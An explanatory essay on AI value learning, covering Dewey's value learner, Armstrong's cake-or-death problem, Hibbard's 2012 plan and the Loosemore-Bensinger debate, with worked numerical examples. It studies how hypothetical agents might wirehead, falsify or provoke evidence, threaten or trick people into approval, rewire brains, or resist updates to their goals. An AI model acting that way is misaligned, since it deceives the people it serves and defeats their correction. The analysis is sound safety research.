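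In a June 2002 email, Yudkowsky said the design was meant to produce an AI that would reach a good understanding of morality whatever its programmers had believed at the start. He felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, because the AI should be able to recognise as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong.

The email includes an imagined conversation in which a programmer teaches an AI called Aileen that if her plans horrify the people who built her, they have probably left something out of her design, even if she cannot see what. Until she is much wiser than they are, she should lean towards deferring to them, because the harm from going along with mistaken programmers can probably be undone, unlike the harm from refusing correct ones. This advice is sensible, but it works only if the programmers learn of a plan before she carries it out.

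In the 2001 document, Yudkowsky also warned that, without very careful definition, the AI's goals would probably become "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust the supergoals". A supergoal is a goal that the AI pursues for its own sake. For example, programmers may label a number in the AI "the probability that this goal is right". If the number goes up whenever someone types "yes", the AI may end up with the goal of getting people to type "yes".

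### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. He began with very intelligent reinforcement learners, which he expected to work at cross-purposes to people. In a common formal model, such an agent acts, observes the result, and repeats this until the end of its life. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(h | e, a) × (r_k + … + r_m)

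Here *e* is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and *h* is one possible complete history of its actions and observations. P(h | e, a) is the probability of that history if the agent now does *a*, and r_k to r_m are the rewards in that history from the present step to the last. The sum runs over all possible histories.

Under the formula, the agent's score doesn't depend on how it gets the rewards, so a robot that can take the parent's reward button will score more by pressing it than by tidying. Bostrom concluded that people's relationship with such an agent is fundamentally antagonistic, because the agent has a strong incentive to free its rewards from human control.

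Dewey's value learner replaces the rewards with an average over a pool of candidate utility functions:

Σ P(h | e, a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

U is one of the candidate utility functions, and U(h) is its score for the whole history h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. The inner sum runs over the pool of candidates and the outer sum over histories, as before. The agent so judges each possible future by the values it would then have reason to think correct.

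Suppose the robot finds a box of old letters in the attic. It considers two goals equally likely. Under goal A, its owner mainly wants more space, and under goal B, she mainly wants to keep mementos. Throwing the letters away is worth 10 under A and 0 under B. Moving them to the garage is worth 6 under both. Throwing them away has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot moves them to the garage.

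Then the owner says, "I can't stand this clutter any more." Suppose she would say this with probability 0.8 if A were right and 0.2 if B were right, so that her remark is four times likelier under A. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Throwing the letters away is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 6 for the garage, so the robot throws them away.

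The same numbers show why the robot might ask her a question before she says anything. Suppose she would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Half the time she will say yes, and the robot will take the action worth 8. Otherwise the probability of A falls to 0.2, and the robot chooses the garage, worth 6. The average is 7, compared with 6 if it acts without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it causes less than one unit of trouble.

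Unlike a value learner, an agent that only wanted to hear the word "good" could pester the owner until she said it, or play a recording of her voice. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on value learning, draws this contrast using the word "friendly". Tricking someone into saying the word would not help a value learner, because the trick would make the word weaker evidence. If the robot threatens the owner until she says "good", she is equally likely to say it under A and B, so the probability of A stays at 0.5. A value learner may even do something it does not expect her to praise, if everything else it has learned suggests the action is right.

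### Values in a sealed envelope

Bostrom explained value learning with a thought experiment in *Superintelligence*. Somebody writes a description of a set of values and seals it in an envelope. Programmers then build an agent with human-level intelligence and give it the goal of realising, as far as possible, the values described in the envelope.

The agent has not read the paper, but it can make informed guesses about the contents. People are more likely to have written about reducing suffering, or even about maximising returns to shareholders, than about covering every lake with plastic bags. The agent can better achieve almost any goal the paper might contain if it learns what that goal is, so it has a reason to investigate. It also has a reason to avoid drastic steps in the meantime, because if the paper probably mentions human welfare, turning the planet into computers could destroy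 what the agent is supposed to protect. The agent's goal stays the same while its beliefs about that goal change.

Bostrom presented Yudkowsky's 2001 design as an attempt to build this kind of agent, with friendliness in place of the letter. At first, the AI knows little more than that its programmers are probably trying to describe some property when they talk about friendliness. It should treat their statements as clues to that property and allow for typing errors and confused explanations, because it is trying to work out what they meant.

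In the real case, nobody has written the letter, so its contents would have to come from something that contains them only implicitly, such as human brains. *Superintelligence 21* lists other possible sources. Paul Christiano, who later worked on training AI from human judgements, suggested using detailed data about a real person to specify a virtual one mathematically. The AI would adopt the values this virtual person would report after being given enormous computing power. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" would have the AI adopt whatever values other AIs elsewhere in the universe have. One reader pointed out that this plan fails if every civilisation tries it, since somebody has to build an AI with values of its own.

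Even with a real envelope, an agent whose goal refers to whatever the envelope contains can replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. The goal therefore has to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time. If programmers define that time by a clock, the agent may move the clock's hands. An agent with the right letter could still pursue an unintended interpretation of its words. Bostrom thought value learning was promising, but he said that nobody yet knew how to use it to give a machine plausible human values.

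### The pool, the prior and the rule for evidence

Dewey claimed that a value learner could learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function if its designers gave it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. This condition is very hard to meet, and the designers also have to supply the candidate utility functions and the *prior*, the probabilities the agent assigns to them before it has any evidence.

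If the right function is missing from the pool, no evidence can add it. Suppose the owner of the letters wants to keep them only until her sister has read them. The robot's pool contains only A and B, so it interprets every complaint about clutter as support for A and eventually becomes 99 per cent sure, wrongly, that A is right. It could still ask the same question, but a "no" would only lower the probability of A to about 96 per cent, and the robot would still throw the letters away. Since no answer could change its decision, it no longer has a reason to ask.

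One reader of *Superintelligence 21* asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool containing an adequate function. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* described a related obstacle, the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values, which hampers efforts to design a machine to learn them.

Designers could make the pool of candidate functions enormous, but then the prior matters more. Many functions will fit everything people have said so far, just as two sets of labels fitted all the training images in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. "Do what the owner wants" and "do what makes the owner sound pleased" agree in most ordinary cases. When they differ, the agent's choice will depend partly on which one its designers made more probable at the start.

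The reading group had its liveliest argument over the rule for evidence. One commenter thought that an AI taught by people shouting "Friendly!" would torture them until they shouted it, because the shout makes an example positive. Another replied that the shout makes something a *training* example but doesn't make it friendly, and that an AI that understood this would gain nothing by forcing people to shout. Both could be right, because they were describing AIs with different rules.

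In the robot's case, a careless designer might treat every complaint about clutter as four times more likely under A, regardless of how the robot obtained it. Three complaints would then raise the probability of A from 50 to more than 98 per cent. If A were the easier goal, the robot could benefit from scattering papers on the floor to provoke complaints. A better rule would give less weight to complaints about a mess the robot had made itself, because they reveal much less about what the owner wants done with her letters.

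*Value learners & wireheading*, a post by a reader of Dewey's paper, points out that once the designers have fixed the pool and the rule, the inner sum in Dewey's formula gives each history a single number. (*Wireheading* means obtaining a reward signal directly, without doing what it was meant to reward.) The sum is therefore an ordinary utility function over histories. The agent's uncertainty does not protect it from badly specified goals, because its designers have still specified a goal, in the form of a rule for interpreting evidence. If that rule gives high scores to histories in which people say convenient things under pressure, the agent will try to bring those histories about. Yudkowsky described this danger in 2001.

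### Steering towards an easier goal

Dewey argued that a value learner cannot purposely shift its probabilities towards the utility function it would prefer, as long as those probabilities are well behaved. When the robot asks about the letters, for example, it thinks the answer is equally likely to raise the probability of A to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. If it could already tell that the answer would favour A, its present probability of A would be higher.

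*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich without knowing whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one for each destination, and it can find out where the customer is for a small penalty. If it judges its actions by its current values, both destinations are equally good, so finding out seems wasteful. To behave sensibly, it has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have after taking them.

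This requirement doesn't reward the drone for picking a convenient utility function, although it may seem to. Suppose a customer is at her distant office, and an app displays her location. A delivery to her home is worth 10 units and one to her office is worth 6. If the drone treats the display only as evidence of where she is, it gains nothing by falsifying it, because it knows that she is still at the office. But if the rule defines the right destination as whatever the app displays, the drone gains four units by changing "work" to "home" and delivering her sandwich to an empty house.

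The drone could also send the customer a false message about a burst pipe. She would hurry home, and home really would be the right destination. The drone would be interpreting the evidence correctly, because it would have changed the fact that the evidence was about. Dewey's reassurance works when the right values are already settled, but not when they depend on something the agent can influence, such as what people will want next year. In 2012, Hibbard found much the same fault in his own design, which would alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

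The designers could tell the drone to go wherever the customer was when she ordered, just as Bostrom wanted the goal to refer to the letter at a particular time. Fixing the time works better for sandwich deliveries than for values, because people change their minds for good reasons, and a machine that followed their opinions from one moment would ignore anything they learned later.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining that the AI has a magic button for rewriting human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility, the design is faulty, even if the AI's only task is to pick out handwritten nines. One possible fix is to have the AI predict how people will update its values using a model in which its actions cannot influence them. The model would be false, but the AI would see no advantage in manipulating anybody. The post calls this a "weird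 doublethink" but notes that it resembles how people reason about moral information.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when an agent would try to manipulate its own moral education. In his main example, an agent thinks the right thing to do is either to bake cakes or to cause deaths, with equal probability. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as one unit of value if it is the right thing. It can also ask its programmers which is right before it acts. If it does not ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the cake.

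| How the agent judges the choice | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values, without knowing the answer | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have later, without knowing the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have later, knowing the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that judges its future actions by its present values refuses to ask, because it foresees that its future self might bake a single cake, which is worth only half a unit by its present values. Armstrong called this the naive version of the problem. The problem disappears if the agent judges its future actions by its future values, as the drone had to do, but he warned that designers could easily make the mistake without noticing.

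That repair does not fix the more sophisticated version of the problem. The agent has worked out that its programmers will say "cake", but its values remain evenly divided between cake and death until it hears them say so. Asking would leave it with the goal it can do less to achieve, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up some utility to make sure someone said "cake".

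A clever agent could get the answer it wanted without lying. Armstrong suggested that it might ask certain questions when people were tired, or use words that it knew they understood differently. If it was supposed to generalise from simple cases, it could present whichever case supported the conclusion it preferred. For example, many people who would pull a lever to divert a runaway train, killing one person to save several, would refuse to push someone in front of the train for the same purpose. In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

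Armstrong's remedy was to make Dewey's reassurance a requirement, which he called *conservation of expected ethics*. For any action the agent considers, the probability it now assigns to each utility function must equal the probability it expects, on average, to assign afterwards. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore already value cake, and it gains nothing by not asking.

Even this rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and expects to learn which is the easy one before it acts. It will then make three of the easy thing, which has an even chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. Suppose also that a reliable person would tell it, if asked, that the right option is the hard one. It would then make one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids asking. This does not break the rule, because the probability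 that cake is right is 0.5 if the agent doesn't ask and still averages 0.5 if it does.

Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement so that it had to hold conditional on every fact. If asking would teach the agent that the easy option is wrong, it must already believe that cake is wrong if cake is easy. He thought an agent that met this condition and judged its future actions by its future values would have no motive to manipulate what it learned. He did not know how to build one, and he suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

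Practical shortcuts create further difficulties. Dewey's formula requires examining every possible history, which no computer could do, so a real agent might look only a fixed distance ahead. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how this can turn an agent against its own future self. In an example from the comments, a man who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due at the end of them. He realises that in two years he will be worrying about repayment, which would spoil his fun, so he would like to make sure that his future self does not look ahead. A machine that can rewrite itself could make that change to its future self.

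Armstrong also offered a rougher design that drops probabilities over values. The agent pursues one utility function until its programmers signal it to switch to another, and it is then compensated for the change. If it expects 10 units from its old function and 4 from the new one, the switch adds 6 to its score, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to block or encourage the signal.

An indifferent agent has its own weaknesses, some of which Armstrong acknowledged. It might not preserve the equipment that receives the signal, or it might build other agents that lack such equipment. It also doesn't care about what it will value later. If a family planned to teach its robot tomorrow to care about the garden, the robot would dig up the garden today if that made the living room slightly tidier.

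## Hibbard's 2012 plan to learn values from conversation

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed that a machine learn to predict what each person would say about a possible future, and then act on those predictions. He wanted to get values from people more directly than Dewey, who left the designers of a value learner to supply its candidate utility functions and its rule for evidence. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, gave the paper a prize at a conference in Oxford that December. Hibbard told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that he was not trying to create AI himself, and compared his work to studying climate change, another unintended consequence of things people want.

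### What translation programs suggested

For generations, linguists wrote down rules of language, but translation programs built on those rules worked poorly because language has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage were more accurate. Hibbard thought statistical learning might also work better than written rules for human values. He had already made this comparison in April, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an online exchange with the Singularity Institute's director.

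He also had evidence that people cannot write their values down. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first released in 2014) describes experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it.

The analogy to translation is imperfect because a translation program only has to write what a good translator would write. A program that predicts what people say about their lives may have learned how they talk, including what they say out of politeness or pride, without learning what they value. Hibbard's plan therefore depends heavily on how the machine asks its questions.

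Learning values this way would require a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has the right values. Hibbard called this a chicken-and-egg problem, and he divided the work between two systems to get around it. An observer would learn about the world without acting in it, and an agent would then use what the observer had learned.

### A system that only watches

The observer looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has seen. It gives each candidate program *q* the score

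P(h | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

Here *h* is the record of events so far, and P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that record. In Hibbard's example, the record contains three observations, 1, 0 and 1, and a simple program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The program therefore produces the record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Each extra bit of length divides the score by four, so a program one bit longer would have to produce the record with probability above 0.512 to score higher. When the record is longer, a complicated program can more easily fit it well enough to make up for the program's length, and Hibbard expected the highest-scoring program to include a model of every person the observer had watched.

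The observer needs a record of machines' actions to learn how people respond to them, but Hibbard did not want the observer itself to act. He proposed instead that many separate AI assistants, each about as intelligent as a human, would talk with people while the observer watched. In the book, each assistant deals with only one person and never communicates with the other assistants. Hibbard argued that this would prevent any of them from building a model of society and using it to manipulate people on a large scale.

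Hibbard proved that the observer would report its best model accurately and do nothing else. The record is complete before the calculation begins, so no report can change it, and the observer never predicts what its report will cause. He admitted that this result might seem obvious. The proof concerns an ideal calculation that nobody could carry out. His method finds the best program by trying every program up to a certain length, and a record of only 1,000 bits would require checking more than 2^1000 programs. A practical system would need a more efficient search, which the proof does not cover.

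### Asking the people in the model

Once the observer has finished, the agent uses its model to compare possible futures. It asks each modelled person, in ordinary language, to rate a future from 0 to 1, with parents or guardians answering for young children. The model may predict several answers, so the agent averages them, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can thus collect ratings of an enormous number of futures, including ones that nobody would think to mention in a written description of their values.

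Hibbard based the plan on an idea from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he defined an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program whose utility comes from winning positions on the board, so it gains nothing by tampering with the sensor that reports its wins. But Everitt and Hutter object that somebody has to write the utility function by hand, which is hard for a goal like making people happy, and harder if the machine's model is a neural network that its designers cannot interpret.

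The 2012 plan answers part of this objection well. The agent questions the modelled people through the same channels the assistants used with the real ones, so its designers don't need to find where the model stores anyone's values.

Everitt and Hutter instead kept the reward signal and treated it as evidence about an unknown utility function. Their agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match what its beliefs about that function would predict. For example, a chess program that hasn't yet learned which positions win would expect a tampered sensor to report a win with certainty, but its beliefs about the position would give a win a lower probability. The rule forbids the tampering because these predictions don't match. Their proof assumes that the person's utility function stays fixed, but Hibbard was also worried about machines that change what people want.

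Hibbard's first version of the rating scheme asked each modelled person to rate the future they lived in. This would have rewarded the agent for altering people, the same fault he conceded in his 2001 proposal. To solve this, he had people, as they were when the agent started work, rate each future.

Suppose the agent can either help a woman find friends or, as in the earlier example, operate on her brain to make her content to look at a wall. Her future self might rate the first outcome 0.8 and the second 1, in which case the agent would operate. Her present self might also rate the first outcome 0.8 but rate the second only 0.05, and the agent would then help her find friends. To get her present self's ratings, the agent runs two copies of the model. One copy produces the future, and the other contains the woman as she is today, who looks around that future and rates it. The agent also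 counts only people on a list drawn up at the start, since it could otherwise create new people who were easy to please.

Hibbard acknowledged that seeing a life is different from living it. A more serious difficulty is that the modelled woman explores only a short stretch of the future and must answer within a time limit. A powerful agent searching for the highest rating may find futures that look wonderful on a short visit but whose worst features she is unlikely to see. Keeping her values fixed would not prevent this, because she would be honestly judging what she saw.

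### Adding up the ratings

Hibbard did not want the agent simply to average everyone's ratings. He wanted it to put each rating through a function that rises more and more slowly, so that the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. He did not choose a particular function, but f(u) = u − u²/4 meets his conditions:

| Change in one person's rating | Change in f(u) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
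| From 0.2 to 0.3 | From 0.19 to 0.2775 | 0.0875 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | From 0.64 to 0.6975 | 0.0575 |

The same improvement is worth about one and a half times as much for the unhappier person. The preference is limited, because helping two people at 0.8 would gain 0.115, still more than helping one person at 0.2. In the book, Hibbard considered having the agent raise only the lowest rating, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He rejected it partly because one person whom nothing could satisfy might leave the agent unable to improve its score. He compared his compromise to progressive taxation and in 2019 called it "a hack".

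The scale from 0 to 1 also limits how much anyone can influence the result, which Hibbard likened to giving each person one vote. But the same change in rating can mean different things for different people. If Ben's ratings swing from 0 to 1 with his football team's results, and Ann's fall only from 0.6 to 0.4 when she loses her home, a simple average gives the football five times as much weight as the loss of the home. Hibbard recognised that adding different people's ratings had no rigorous basis, but he thought the alternative was to impose one person's values on everyone.

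Hibbard was confident that the plan would at least prevent human extinction, because he expected every sane person to rate extinction close to zero. Muehlhauser had challenged a similar claim in their exchange, pointing out that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to humanity because it would end suffering. Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal", but held that such philosophers do not represent human values. He seems right that a few unusual ratings would make little difference to an average over billions of people, provided the model predicts the other ratings correctly.

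An average protects minorities much less. Suppose 100 people all rate their present lives at 0.6, and a plan would raise 95 of them to 0.7 but reduce the other five to 0. Under the function above, the gain is 95 × 0.0675, or about 6.4, and the loss is 5 × 0.51, or about 2.6, so the agent would go ahead. It would hold back only if enough of the 95 rated the future lower because of what happened to the five. Hibbard had told Muehlhauser in April that "semantic surgery" on people's values might have to filter out wishes to subjugate or destroy other groups, but the paper contains no such filter. The book openly accepts the risk, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

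### Keeping up with people who change

An agent that always used the ratings of 2012 would eventually serve people who no longer existed. Hibbard asked in the book whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wanted the agent to relearn its model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. The agent would also update the list of people, and those already on it would decide by consensus who else counted as human. This gives a way to decide the cases Muehlhauser had raised, such as people with heavily enhanced brains or minds copied onto computers, but newcomers would depend on the goodwill of existing members.

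Updating brings back the conflict that Armstrong described, because an agent that scores plans by today's ratings has a reason to remove the updates from its own program or to stop people from changing their minds. In his paper, Hibbard made updating part of the agent's definition rather than the agent's choice, but the agent still has a reason to interfere. He recognised this conflict when he wrote the book.

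The same choice between old and new values later arose in systems that people had built. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that common training methods treat changing preferences as fixed. It argues that these methods can reward a system for influencing what people want or for keeping their present wants from changing. In one example, an assistant maximises Alice's future satisfaction in a way that would horrify her present self.

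Hibbard's own attempt at a repair was a "self-modelling agent" that looks back at how its past actions turned out. Suppose it ran a publicity campaign, and people as they were before the campaign would rate the following year at 0.5, while the same people after the campaign rate it at 0.9. The year is the same, so the extra 0.4 must come from a change in the people, and the agent gives the campaign a score of 0. Hibbard offered three versions of this test, the strictest of which rejects an action if it raises people's ratings in this way at any later time. The agent then learns to predict the scores of new actions from the scores of old ones.

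Hibbard argued that because the agent learns from ratings that were updated all along, it would come to treat updating as part of its goal and have no reason to prevent further updates. In a 2015 interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the design to DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which also learned to estimate the value of an action directly from experience.

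The test would catch crude manipulation, but it would also reject some good influences. If an agent's music lessons led a town to enjoy its concerts more, people would rate the same year higher after the lessons than before, and the lessons would score 0. The test also needs a record of what an action did to people. A new kind of manipulation has no such record, so the agent has to guess the result from its experience with other actions, and its first wrong guess could do a great deal of harm.

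### What the plan takes for granted

Hibbard expected machines to learn about values from large amounts of human language, and he wanted a learned model to stand in for human raters, who could never judge every case. Both ideas later became important in practice, though reward models stand in for raters in a much simpler way than he proposed.

But his solution to the chicken-and-egg problem assumes that much of the problem is already solved, because the assistants have to be safe and as intelligent as people before the observer has learned anything about values. Keeping the assistants apart may stop them from manipulating a whole society, but an assistant with human-level intelligence could still deceive or exploit the one person it talks to every day.

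The observer also has to watch nearly everyone closely enough to predict their answers. Hibbard called the design intrusive and admitted it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He suggested that people might agree to be modelled in return for having their values counted. He still thought the greatest danger was political, because a machine that understood everyone's values could just as easily serve a few wealthy owners.

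By 2019, Hibbard considered his 2012 paper largely forgotten. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he took some comfort from the AI researcher Stuart Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, whose ideas he thought were very similar to his own. Russell wanted machines to begin uncertain about human preferences and to learn them from human behaviour. Like Hibbard, he suggested showing people possible future lives and asking which they preferred. Hibbard regretted only that he had not cited earlier research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do.

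The two approaches differ more than Hibbard acknowledged. His observer considers many programs but passes on only the most probable one, even if another is almost as likely. The agent then rates futures using only what it has learned so far, so nothing a real person might say tomorrow can affect how it compares its plans today. Dewey's robot had a reason to ask its owner about the old letters before throwing them away. Hibbard's agent would consult its model of her instead, and would have no reason to check with her even if the model was wrong.

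## Whether understanding "good" brings the wish to do it

Hibbard's 2012 agent would have had a detailed model of what people value, but he still had to write the rule that made it act on that model. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought that a highly intelligent machine could hardly understand people so well and still act against everything it understood. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked stories in which a machine tries to make people happy and does something horrible to them. The nanny comes from a magazine article by Gary Marcus, who imagined a computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In a MIRI version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky's example of the tiny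 smiling faces is another such story.

### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore's argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine that nobody can stop must be extremely good at reasoning about the world, including people and itself.
2. It would therefore know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. It would also have overwhelming evidence, including people's protests, that the drip is not what "make people happy" meant.
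4. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its own conclusion as beyond question.
5. No coherent intelligence could do that while knowing that it makes mistakes.

He concluded that a machine foolish enough to consider the drip benevolent could not also be clever enough to be unstoppable. Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about the smiling faces.

Loosemore used the term *doctrine of logical infallibility* for treating a conclusion as beyond question. A machine that follows the doctrine can still be uncertain about a plan, concluding for example that the drip has a 93 per cent chance of being the best one, but it will not let anything outside the calculation make it doubt the calculation. Loosemore thought any capable machine would have good reasons for such doubt, because it could not always tell what an abstract word covers, its probabilities might be wrong, and it would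 have to cut its searches short, so a conclusion might depend on where it stopped.

Loosemore also argued that the fault would show up early, and that nobody would keep developing an AI that had it until the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, imagined programmers who ask an AI to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. To pass these tests, the AI needs to know a great deal about what people mean, and it would have to discard all of that knowledge to arrive at the dopamine drip. In Loosemore's version of the example, the AI writes a sonnet when the programmers ask it to stack the blocks. It explains that it knows sonnets have nothing to do with stacking blocks, but that its planning module rated the sonnet as the best plan.

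Sotala had defended MIRI's position and at first missed the point of the paper, but this argument persuaded him that many of the standard thought experiments were misleading. It is a good argument against the idea of a machine that misunderstands requests in general, but a weaker one when the machine's fault doesn't affect its test results. Suppose one AI stacks blocks because it wants what its programmers want, and another does so because stacking blocks earns their approval. Both would pass the tests. If an AI wrote sonnets instead, it would lose approval at once, and its programmers would notice and fix it. But the approval-seeking AI would have no reason to pursue the drip until it was able to install one.

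### Goals made of many weak constraints

Loosemore blamed the horror stories on a kind of design he called *canonical logical AI*. Such an AI represents both its knowledge and its goals as statements whose parts each stand for something definite in the world. It chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, so one badly worded goal can ruin everything it does.

Loosemore preferred a design he called *swarm relaxation*, which resembles a neural network. Its many small elements, most of which mean nothing individually, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. People seem to read bad handwriting this way. A smudged word on a shopping list could be "beans" or "bears", and the shop, the other items and the reader's dinner plans all make "beans" more likely, though none is conclusive alone. Loosemore expected a swarm system's motivation to work like its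 thinking, so a plan to make people happy would have to fit everything the system had learned about happiness.

Invented scores can show the difference, though such a system would not calculate explicit ones. Suppose a plan gets up to 5 points for the pleasure it gives and loses 1 point for each of ten constraints it breaks, such as respecting people's wishes and leaving them free to see their friends. The drip gets all 5 points for pleasure but breaks all ten constraints, so it scores 5 − 10 = −5. A shorter working week gets 2 points for pleasure and breaks one constraint, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1 and ranks above the drip. If only pleasure counted, the drip would rank higher, by 5 points to 2.

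The protection depends on the weights, however. If a strong enough drip scored 50 points for pleasure, it would still have the highest total after losing ten. The system must also apply the constraints to its own choices, not merely know that people care about them.

Loosemore pointed out that nobody had ever built a canonical logical AI with general intelligence, whereas the world already contained about seven billion people, whom he counted as swarm relaxation systems. This is decent evidence that such a system can be intelligent, but much weaker evidence that an intelligent one will be kind. People can understand what others want and still hurt them, as torturers do.

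Loosemore ended his paper by predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm system. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason to doubt this. Like the household robot whose utility function left out the vase, an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom allowed exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become compassionate or one that changes its goals to win others' trust. Loosemore's machine would need a similar motive, because noticing that its goal conflicts with what its makers meant would not lead it to rebuild itself unless it already cared about the conflict.

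### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). He thought people imagined a program as a set of instructions to a little ghost inside the computer, which reads them and decides whether they make sense. One of his examples is a programming student whose code printed a shopping bill before calculating the total, so it always printed zero. The student protested that the right solution was logical and that the computer should put the instructions in the right order.

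Yudkowsky argued that a computer contains no information about what the student wanted unless somebody builds it in. A commenter replied that the student was partly right, because some programming languages do work out the order automatically. The exchange illustrates the whole dispute, since a machine can correct its instructions in light of what people meant, but only if its design makes it do so.

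Loosemore answered that this needed no ghost, because another part of the program, which he called *checking code*, could compare the machine's plans with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes. But he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Programmers who tried to write an instruction that meant "do what I mean" could get that wrong too.

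Loosemore found it odd that a machine supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking. He had caught a real slip between two designs. He had in mind a machine that may do nothing until someone approves its plan, so it would need permission before rewiring anyone. Yudkowsky's warning applies to a machine that merely scores points for approval, which gives it a reason to rewire the programmers first.

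A rule against acting without approval has to define both acting and approval. Describing a plan to the programmers is already an action, and a clever description could win approval for almost anything. In an online discussion of his paper, Loosemore suggested that the AI check whether a plan would give people choices or force something on them, and consult a sample of people if it involved force. A critic replied that the AI's concept might match "force" in every example anyone had tried but leave out some kinds of manipulation. Loosemore thought a swarm system would automatically count manipulation as force, because the idea is so closely tied to deception and harm, but neither of them could test this on a working machine.

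### What the genie does not care about

The best-known version of the reply to Loosemore is Rob Bensinger's, from September 2013. It predates the Maverick Nanny paper and responds to an earlier article that made the same argument. Bensinger imagined summoning a superintelligence, wishing for his values to be fulfilled, and ending up in a heap of ashes. The machine was superintelligent, so it was neither too stupid to understand him nor too weak to help, and nobody had built it to hate him. The essay's slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", gives the remaining explanation, that the machine understood his wish but had no motivation to fulfill it.

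Suppose programmers want people to be happy and give a machine the goal of raising the level of dopamine in human brains. The machine pursues exactly that goal, so it is not disobeying its instructions. It knows that the programmers meant something else, and may be able to predict their protests word for word, but nothing in its goal gives their intention any weight. This distinction between knowing what people intend and caring about it mattered again when Matthew Barnett reread the essay in the light of language models.

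This reply denies the fourth step in Loosemore's argument. The machine need not think its reasoning infallible, because it has made no mistake and agrees with the programmers on every question of fact, including what they meant. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore on LessWrong, makes the same point. The AI would listen to and understand the protests, but they would not change its behaviour. Another participant suggested that Loosemore was really describing *goal* infallibility. If a machine's goal concerns brain chemistry, no speech about true happiness can show it that its goal is wrong.

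Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traced the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers on morals slide from describing how the world is to saying how it ought to be. In Yudkowsky's terms, a utility function contains information that is not in the agent's beliefs. Two machines could agree about every fact, yet one could prefer a galaxy of happy, varied minds and the other a galaxy of paperclips.

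Bostrom generalised this in his *orthogonality thesis*, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

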